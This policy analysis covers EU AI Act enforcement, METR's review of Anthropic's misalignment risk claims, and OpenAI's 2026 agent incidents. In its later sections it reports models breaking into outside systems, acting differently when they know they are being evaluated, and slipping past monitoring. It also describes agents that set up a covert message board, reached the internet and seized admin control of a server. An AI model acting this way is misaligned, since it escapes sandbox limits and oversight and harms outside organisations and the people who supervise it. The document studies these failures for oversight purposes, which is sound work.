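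The Act does not define a safe state. Software that screens job applications is easy to stop, but applicants can still lose out if their forms sit unread until the vacancy closes. A safe state would probably mean that the software sends no automatic rejections and a recruiter reads the waiting applications.

### Standards, and who does the checking

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that the articles lack. The European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission lists the accepted ones in the EU's Official Journal. According to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a provider that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity. An authority that thinks the system breaks the rules has to show why. A provider may ignore the standards, but it must show by other means that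 its system's accuracy or oversight is good enough.

These standards are late. The first to reach public comment was the draft on quality management, in October 2025. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still cited the "delayed preparation of standards" as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties, and named no standard that was ready. Finished international documents do not replace them. ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, may help an engineer design a stop function, but following it gives no presumption of conformity under the Act.

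Before sale, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment. The assessor depends on the type of system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and most other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider if it has applied harmonised standards in full, otherwise an outside body |
| AI in medical devices and other Annex I products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often an outside body |

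The outside assessors, called notified bodies, can ask for more evidence, and can run their own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. The July amendments confirm that adding AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

The maker of a hiring tool therefore assesses itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows compliance, and that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

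One objection is that this tests paperwork, not performance. Suppose the provider tries its tool on 2,000 old applications and finds that older and younger candidates pass at the same rate. Every document could be accurate and the tool could still discriminate two years later, when different people apply. But the documents have to report real tests, and an authority can compare them with the system's behaviour in use. It can also demand the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. This is a fair defence of documentation but a weaker one of self-assessment, because the company that profits from the sale chooses the metric, sets the pass mark and runs the test.

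### A hiring tool and the legal clock

An invented case shows how the duties fit together. In January 2028, a software company starts selling a tool that scores job applications, and a logistics firm uses it to decide which applications a recruiter reads. The tool has no access to applicants' ages. In a normal month, 1,000 people under 50 and 200 aged 50 or over apply. The tool passes 30% of each group, or 300 younger and 60 older applicants.

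A department store with mostly older staff then closes. The firm now gets 400 older applicants a month, many of whom have been out of work since the closure. The tool has learned from past hiring decisions that a recent gap in employment is a bad sign, so it gives these applicants lower scores. It still passes 60 older applicants a month, but that is now only 15%.

A recruiter who looks only at the shortlist will notice nothing, because it still contains 300 younger and 60 older people. To detect the problem, someone has to compare the people who passed with the people who applied. With these numbers, one week of applications would show a gap too large to put down to chance. But suppose nobody makes this comparison until a rejected applicant complains after 60 days.

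| Day | What happens | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pass rate for older applicants falls | Deployer and provider must already be monitoring (Articles 26 and 72) |
| 60 | An applicant complains, and the firm starts to compare pass rates | No deadline for finding the problem |
| 65 | The firm confirms the gap, suspends the tool, and informs the provider and the authority | Suspension and notice without undue delay (Article 26) |
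| 80 | Last day for the provider's incident report | 15 days after becoming aware (Article 73) |
| 87 | Last day for the authority's first response | 7 days after the report (Article 73) |
| 150 | The authority finds that the tool breaks the rules | No deadline for the evaluation (Article 79) |
| 171 | Last day to correct, withdraw or recall the tool | At most 15 working days after the order (Article 79) |

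The deployer must suspend use of the tool if it has reason to consider that the tool, used as instructed, may present a risk. Risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and EU law forbids age discrimination in hiring, including discrimination through an apparently neutral criterion that the employer cannot justify. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Applicants must be told that such a system helps make decisions about them, which makes a complaint more likely.

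As soon as the provider has reason to think that the system does not comply, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20). It must also warn its other customers, whose applicants may be affected by the same fault. This duty to warn is one of the more useful in the Act, because each employer sees only its own applicants and no one but the provider knows who else uses the tool.

Article 73 generally gives the provider 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt, so the problem with the hiring tool qualifies. If customers in several countries have the same problem, the provider may have only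 2 days.

The Act also gives some protection to the evidence. While looking for the cause, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation unless it tells the authority first.

All the reporting deadlines start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so none of them limits the 60 days in which nobody knew. Article 72 is meant to shorten that period by requiring the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, but the provider of a hiring tool depends on employers for those data. The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation. Authorities will probably find plans in different formats harder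 to compare.

In the example, at the old pass rate, 60 more older applicants would have passed each month. If the new applicants are as well qualified as the earlier ones, the tool has wrongly rejected about 130 people by day 65. If the firm decides that the gap is harmless and keeps using the tool until the authority's deadline on day 171, that number rises to about 340. The authority's powers limit the damage, but the deployer can prevent much more of it by acting promptly.

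### What the authority can order

If a company does not comply in time, the authority can itself prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. It must notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take similar steps. If someone objects, the Commission has six months to decide whether the measure was right. For practices that the Act bans outright, the deadlines are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

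Neighbouring articles cover less typical cases. Article 80 lets an authority reclassify a system whose provider wrongly claimed it was not high-risk. Article 82 lets an authority demand measures against the risk from a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. That matters for drift, because the hiring tool could have passed an honest assessment in 2027. Article 83 covers formal faults such as a missing CE mark.

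Article 3(16) defines a recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service, or disable its use. A withdrawal only stops the system from reaching new customers. If the authority withdraws the hiring tool, the logistics firm can keep using its copy, so protecting the firm's applicants requires a recall or a separate restriction. The definition is narrower than the American ones, under which Waymo's school-bus software update counted as a recall. Under the AI Act, an update that fixes a system in use would be a corrective action rather than a recall.

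Like the other instruments in Perez's survey, the Act does not specify who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. It does require a new conformity assessment if the provider retrains the hiring tool in a way that affects compliance and was not planned for in the original assessment, but the hiring tool's provider would again carry out the assessment itself. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance are exempt, much as they are under the FDA's change control plans.

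A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the July amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms. If the tool's provider is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, it faces a fine of at most €600,000.

### What applies in December 2026

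| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on sale by then) |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on sale by then) |
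| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

The newest ban covers a general image generator that can foreseeably produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must include correcting misuse that people observe or report, so whether the system is lawful depends partly, and unusually, on how its provider responds after release.

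The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the high-risk duties mainly because the standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise compliance. Companies would have had to spend heavily to comply with rules whose details were unsettled, and might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared. The Commission originally wanted to link the start date to the availability of standards. The final text sets fixed dates instead, so a further delay in the standards will not automatically delay the duties.

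Critics of the delay, including the EU's data protection authorities in a January 2026 opinion, worried about how long people would go without the protections. AI is already screening job applicants and scoring borrowers. Waiting for standards also rewards slowness in writing them, and industry experts play a large part in that work. The amendments give employers that use hiring tools a 16-month pause, but National Law Review rightly warns companies not to treat them as a broad pause of the Act as a whole.

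The effect will last longer than 16 months because of an exemption for older systems. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market at the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. If the invented hiring tool had first gone on sale in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the provider could have kept selling it without any of the duties in the table of days above.

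This exemption works badly when a system drifts. The hiring tool began to discriminate because the applicants changed, while its design stayed the same. Such a tool would remain exempt however badly it performed, and retraining it to remove the fault might end the exemption, which would give the provider a reason not to fix it. Rejected applicants could still seek a remedy under discrimination and data protection law, but they would have to find the problem themselves. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but there is no such deadline for those used by private employers.

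### The first national inspections

Member states should have named their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, the EU's lawmakers still described the authorities as delayed. Denmark moved faster than most. It divided market surveillance among its Agency for Digital Government, its data protection authority and its court administration, according to *EU AI Act implementation Denmark published its national law*.

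Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing was a sensible choice because the Act bans most software that infers workers' emotions, and call centres are an obvious market for programs that analyse an employee's tone of voice.

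These inspections do not test enforcement of the rules for high-risk systems. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that the Danish law supplementing the Act so far covers only enforcement of the bans. Denmark plans to add to it when further duties start to apply. An inspector enforcing a ban has to establish whether a company uses a certain kind of system, which is relatively simple. It will take more expertise and better access to data to decide whether a permitted hiring tool is accurate enough, or whether its overseers can stop it in practice.

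The July amendments made the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising providers whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models. Exceptions include law enforcement, critical infrastructure and most regulated products. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If the hiring tool's provider had developed the underlying model itself, the AI Office would supervise the provider, while the national authority would still supervise the logistics firm. A national authority that suspects such a provider can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

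For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises, order a company to explain how its system works, and require it to keep data. It can also make a company's promises legally binding. A company that defies a decision risks a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that would be up to about €2.7 million a day.

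The procedure is still unfinished. The Commission has drafted rules on when its powers expire and how companies may see the evidence against them. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits. Protecting third parties could matter a good deal for detection. An employee or researcher who knows about a fault may be the only source other than the company, and will hesitate to come forward if the company can identify them.

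### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, so its provider cannot test it against a single intended use. The Act regulates these models separately from high-risk systems. All providers must document their models and follow a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, classed as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

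The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted for the Commission by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that follows it defines in advance how much risk it will accept, tests for dangers that include cyberattacks and loss of control, and sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. Incident reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

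OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties bind every provider, so Meta has to demonstrate compliance another way. The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in July that the code gives no presumption of conformity, although a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate. Much of the code also lets the company decide which risks are acceptable, so it has the same weakness as self-assessment under Article 9.

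Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and if necessary to its source code |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

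The Commission's powers build on each other. It can evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can demand measures against such a risk under Article 93 only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Before doing so, it may open a dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The term in Article 93 is "requesting" measures, but a provider that refuses can be fined. A provider also risks a fine if it gives misleading answers or denies access to the model, so it cannot safely stall the process early.

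This sequence protects companies from hasty decisions, but it has no fixed deadline and would be slow in an emergency. An agent can do irreversible damage in minutes, while evaluating a large model is likely to take weeks. The powers are better suited to a persistent weakness, such as inadequate safeguards against misuse, than to an attack in progress.

It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve. Article 3(16) defines recall for AI systems, and the Act has no separate definition for models. If a model runs only on its provider's servers, a recall would presumably mean cutting off customers in the EU. A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It also might not protect Europe from an agent that runs elsewhere, since a program on an American server can reach a European website even if no one in Europe can buy the model.

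Article 2(8) further limits the Act by exempting research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026 during internal tests. A provider could argue that the Act did not yet apply to an unreleased model, even though it harmed outsiders. The Commission could reply that the provider also sells related models and must manage the risks of developing them. No court has decided the question.

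### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission started with information requests. At the end of August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Some concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models, others copyright and transparency. They went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, but said it was in close contact with both.

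On 11 September, after reports of further incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He also said the Act was "fully enforced", but this is true at most of the bans and the rules on general-purpose models, since the high-risk duties had just been postponed. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents. The statement was a warning and did not start a recall.

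OpenAI had filed an incident report by 7 September, but Regnier would not disclose when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its duty to report without undue delay. A regulator may have good reasons to keep a report's content confidential, particularly if it describes a security weakness, but there is less apparent reason to withhold the date.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was meanwhile testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests matter because the Commission has few evaluators of its own. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. That is about one for every provider that later received a request. The AI Office as a whole is larger and can hire outside experts. The July amendments call for "adequate resources" but leave the amount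 to the EU's normal budget procedure.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a provider of a general-purpose model or ordered one to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Four months is a short time for an investigation that might end in court, so the lack of penalties is little evidence of whether the Commission is willing to act. The requests may also have had some effect already. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company risks a fine for refusing a request, wherever it has its headquarters.

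### Who decides that a system must stop?

Perez's main objection to the Act is that it relies on the companies it regulates to stop their own systems. Under Article 14, only the deployer's overseers, and no public authority, may use the stop function. Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend use only when it has reason to think there is a risk.

A firm can have "reason to consider" that a tool presents a risk without believing that it does. If the logistics firm had the complaint and the pass rates, an authority can later conclude that it should have suspended the tool, and fine it for failing to do so. The threat of a fine discourages firms from ignoring such evidence, but it is a weak deterrent if they expect nobody to find out. The legal definition of risk is also open to argument, because it covers only harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An employer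 could sincerely think that employment gaps are a fair criterion and that the lower pass rate for older applicants is therefore acceptable.

Defenders of the Act can also point out that authorities can order a recall under Article 79, even if they cannot shut a system down themselves. EU market surveillance law, which also applies to AI systems, goes further. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, an authority can have access to a website blocked, which could cut off an online hiring tool without the provider's help. Perez's criticism is therefore strongest for the period before the authority knows enough to issue an order, which lasted 150 days in the example.

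Giving officials direct access to the stop function would not obviously be better. An authority that could switch off thousands of companies' systems would attract hackers, and it would usually know less than the deployer about what a sudden stop would disrupt. South Korea's emergency shutdown is a compromise in which the company stops the system at an agency's request, but it covers only physical danger, so it would not help the older job applicants.

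A more modest remedy would leave the decision to suspend with the company but set the threshold in advance. The Commission could recommend, in its guidance on monitoring plans, that providers state which result should lead to suspension. For the hiring tool, the plan might require the employer to suspend it if older applicants pass at less than four-fifths of the rate for younger ones over two weeks. The tool's ratio fell from 1 to 0.5, so a company that checked would have had to suspend it after 14 days instead of 65, and the tool would have wrongly rejected about 28 people instead of 130. The authority could also check later whether the company had followed its own rule, without having to guess what the company believed at the time.

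## Checking a developer's safety claims: METR's review of Anthropic

The provider of a hiring tool assesses itself under the EU AI Act, and developers of the most capable models do much the same for catastrophic risks. A developer writes a safety framework listing the dangers it will look for and the precautions it will take. It then tests its models, publishes a report on the remaining risk, and concludes that the models meet its own standard.

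Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims, but usually only on terms the developer accepts. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or takes actions that the people responsible for it did not intend.

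### Anthropic's claim

In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. The blogger Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, since a promise tied to a particular test becomes meaningless once the test no longer suits newer models, but outsiders can't hold a company to a standard it is free to reinterpret.

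The risk report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating covered Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic used heavily for its own work and did not plan to release.

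Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is in effect a safety case, a form of argument that OpenAI has also adopted. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly, and that the misalignment it already knew about would do little damage. It thought it very unlikely that a model was severely misaligned in all circumstances without anyone noticing. If a model were misaligned in all circumstances, Anthropic considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A model might also be misaligned only in particular circumstances, but Anthropic expected this to cause little harm and expected its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe.

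### What METR concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or deleted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions.

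*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the reviewers agreed the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models follow human intentions. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed the risk if it had been high.

An invented calculation shows why the reason for a low rating matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards then fail to stop it:

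*10% × 1% × 50% = 0.05%*

If the next model has a 20% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises twentyfold to 1%. To bring it back to 0.05%, the company would need safeguards that fail only 2.5% of the time. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models it considered, not to stronger ones.

Capability is also getting harder to measure. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In a June progress report, METR (2026) noted that current agents could recreate complex programs, a task that would take people weeks.

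Anthropic had used a benchmark to measure how well its models could act covertly. Jurkovic and colleagues considered it a poor guide to whether a model could evade the company's own monitoring, because it left out tactics that models later used in real incidents. Anthropic had also argued that severe misalignment appearing only in particular circumstances was unlikely, but some of those incidents involved it.

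Anthropic's private version gave examples of worrying past behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker, and the risk of models sabotaging safety research higher, than the public version suggested. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the items it had withheld. They also recommended that testers attack the whole monitoring system to find its gaps, and that Anthropic consider how AI could undermine the company's own decisions about safety.

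Some of this monitoring checks the models' work only afterwards, too late to prevent a first harmful step. But Anthropic also has safeguards that block actions as they happen, such as restricted test environments and human review of code.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to these criticisms. It had already conceded some of them in its report, including that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believed.

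METR had previously accepted Anthropic's conclusions while doubting the evidence. In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of that model's limited abilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR found the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, mainly because its own tests and the lack of public reports suggested the model could not automate research.

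METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic may make it look too lenient, but the conclusions may also have been right. METR disagreed more sharply in its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

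### From passing a test to being safe in use

A developer whose model passes its safety tests may conclude that the model is safe in use. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The tests cover the conditions in which people use the model.
2. The model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.
3. The evaluator sees enough to judge the results.
4. The system does not change afterwards.

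Even realistic tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, if customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would fail about 3,000 times a day.

Developers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts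 that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Safeguards may also be missing in parts of a company's operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for these chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A test with the filters on would not have covered the system the contractors used. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

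As for the second premise, good results are difficult to interpret because models can behave differently when someone is testing them and are becoming harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and some safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

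Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may be better trained, or they may be more aware that they are being evaluated. If awareness explains the improvement, some of it may disappear in ordinary use.

The developer largely determines what an evaluator sees. For its October review, METR had only Anthropic's own account. It had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic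 had made deletions, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

The last premise tends to fail because developers keep releasing new models. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after the date Anthropic's rating applied to. By then, it had already published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A model can also be dangerous before its release, when its developer uses it internally, so a single check at launch comes too late for some risks and misses others that arise later. Regular assessments of the whole company would better cover the periods before and after release.

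### What California and New York can enforce

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns parts of this voluntary arrangement into law. Companies that develop the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

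Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so Mythos 5's behaviour in the British test might not have qualified.

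SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general could sue a developer that knew its monitoring did not work but claimed that it did. A developer that honestly draws a conclusion from weak evidence, as METR thinks Anthropic did, would probably not break this rule.

The duty to follow a published framework also gives developers a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policies, points out that the company wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defends this too as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also counts Anthropic's support for SB 53 among the sacrifices it has made for safety, and says the company argued for a stronger version. But more recently, a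 leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic would have overridden a good deal of state law.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties will run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

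SB 53 requires developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. It also doesn't give California a power like the European Commission's to conduct its own evaluations of a model. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that breaks this pledge mainly risks its reputation, although California can penalize a company for breaking its published framework.

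The same month, Amodei proposed a more demanding arrangement in which every leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work on these terms, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk team. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the design of the models.

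Anthropic now divides outside evaluators into three tiers, which 春夏冬 describes as follows.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow study | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| 2 | A wider range of information | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can delete certain kinds of information |
| 3 (METR) | Much of what an employee can see, including training and safeguards at work | The same as in tier 2 |

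Anthropic has the final say on which information it may delete, but evaluators in the two upper tiers can tell the public whether they think a deletion was justified. For the November study of its research, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, a broader right than the one in the table.

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can examine that material and publish a reasoned conclusion. The company compares this to banking, where supervisors place examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do.

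METR's record provides some evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in only because it was preparing transcripts for METR. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research.

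METR has less authority over Anthropic than a banking supervisor has over a bank. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to change. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. An accountant with ties this close to a company might have to withdraw from auditing it.

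Funding creates a further conflict of interest. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, although it would prefer a pooled fund or government money, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). No such arrangement exists yet. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments and is discussing whether nonprofits could pay for part of their own work inside Anthropic. Doing so would reduce the conflict, but smaller evaluators may not be able to afford it.

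Access also creates a security risk, because a team that knows several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Anthropic isolates the six evaluators from METR's other staff. It also withholds the design of its models, because a leak would be damaging and the information rarely matters for assessing risk. Withholding the design is reasonable, provided the evaluators can challenge that decision when the design matters.

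A good evaluation needs expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). There are still no common standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so one developer's "independent evaluation" may be far less thorough than another's.

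Of these objections, METR's lack of authority is the hardest to answer with a voluntary arrangement. More money and staff would help METR find problems, but Anthropic would still decide what to do about them. A law could require developers to admit evaluators and require the findings to go to a regulator with the power to restrict a model. Until then, Anthropic could set a threshold in advance, like the one suggested for the hiring tool, and restrict a model if evaluators find, for example, that it can reliably get past the company's monitoring.

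## OpenAI's agent incidents and pauses of 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, voluntarily paused some of its most advanced research in August 2026 and again in September. Both pauses came after its agents had accessed the internet without permission. Before the first pause, the agents had also broken into other organisations' systems.

Most of the agents ran on models that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI trains agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. It trains and tests them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. In some tests, OpenAI turns off the safeguards used in customers' versions to measure the most a model can do, which leaves little to restrain the agent if the sandbox fails.

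### Warnings in May and June

On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not open, so it left a note on a shared server asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and began to use the server as a message board, according to OpenAI's August technical report. By 26 May, some agents were also reaching the internet. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling security incidents still did not know about the message board.

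On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and saw that agents were using the server to communicate. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI had detected the activity and could have switched off its own test at any time, so the failure was in the decision not to stop it.

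Heavy use by the agents then brought the server down late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weakness. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

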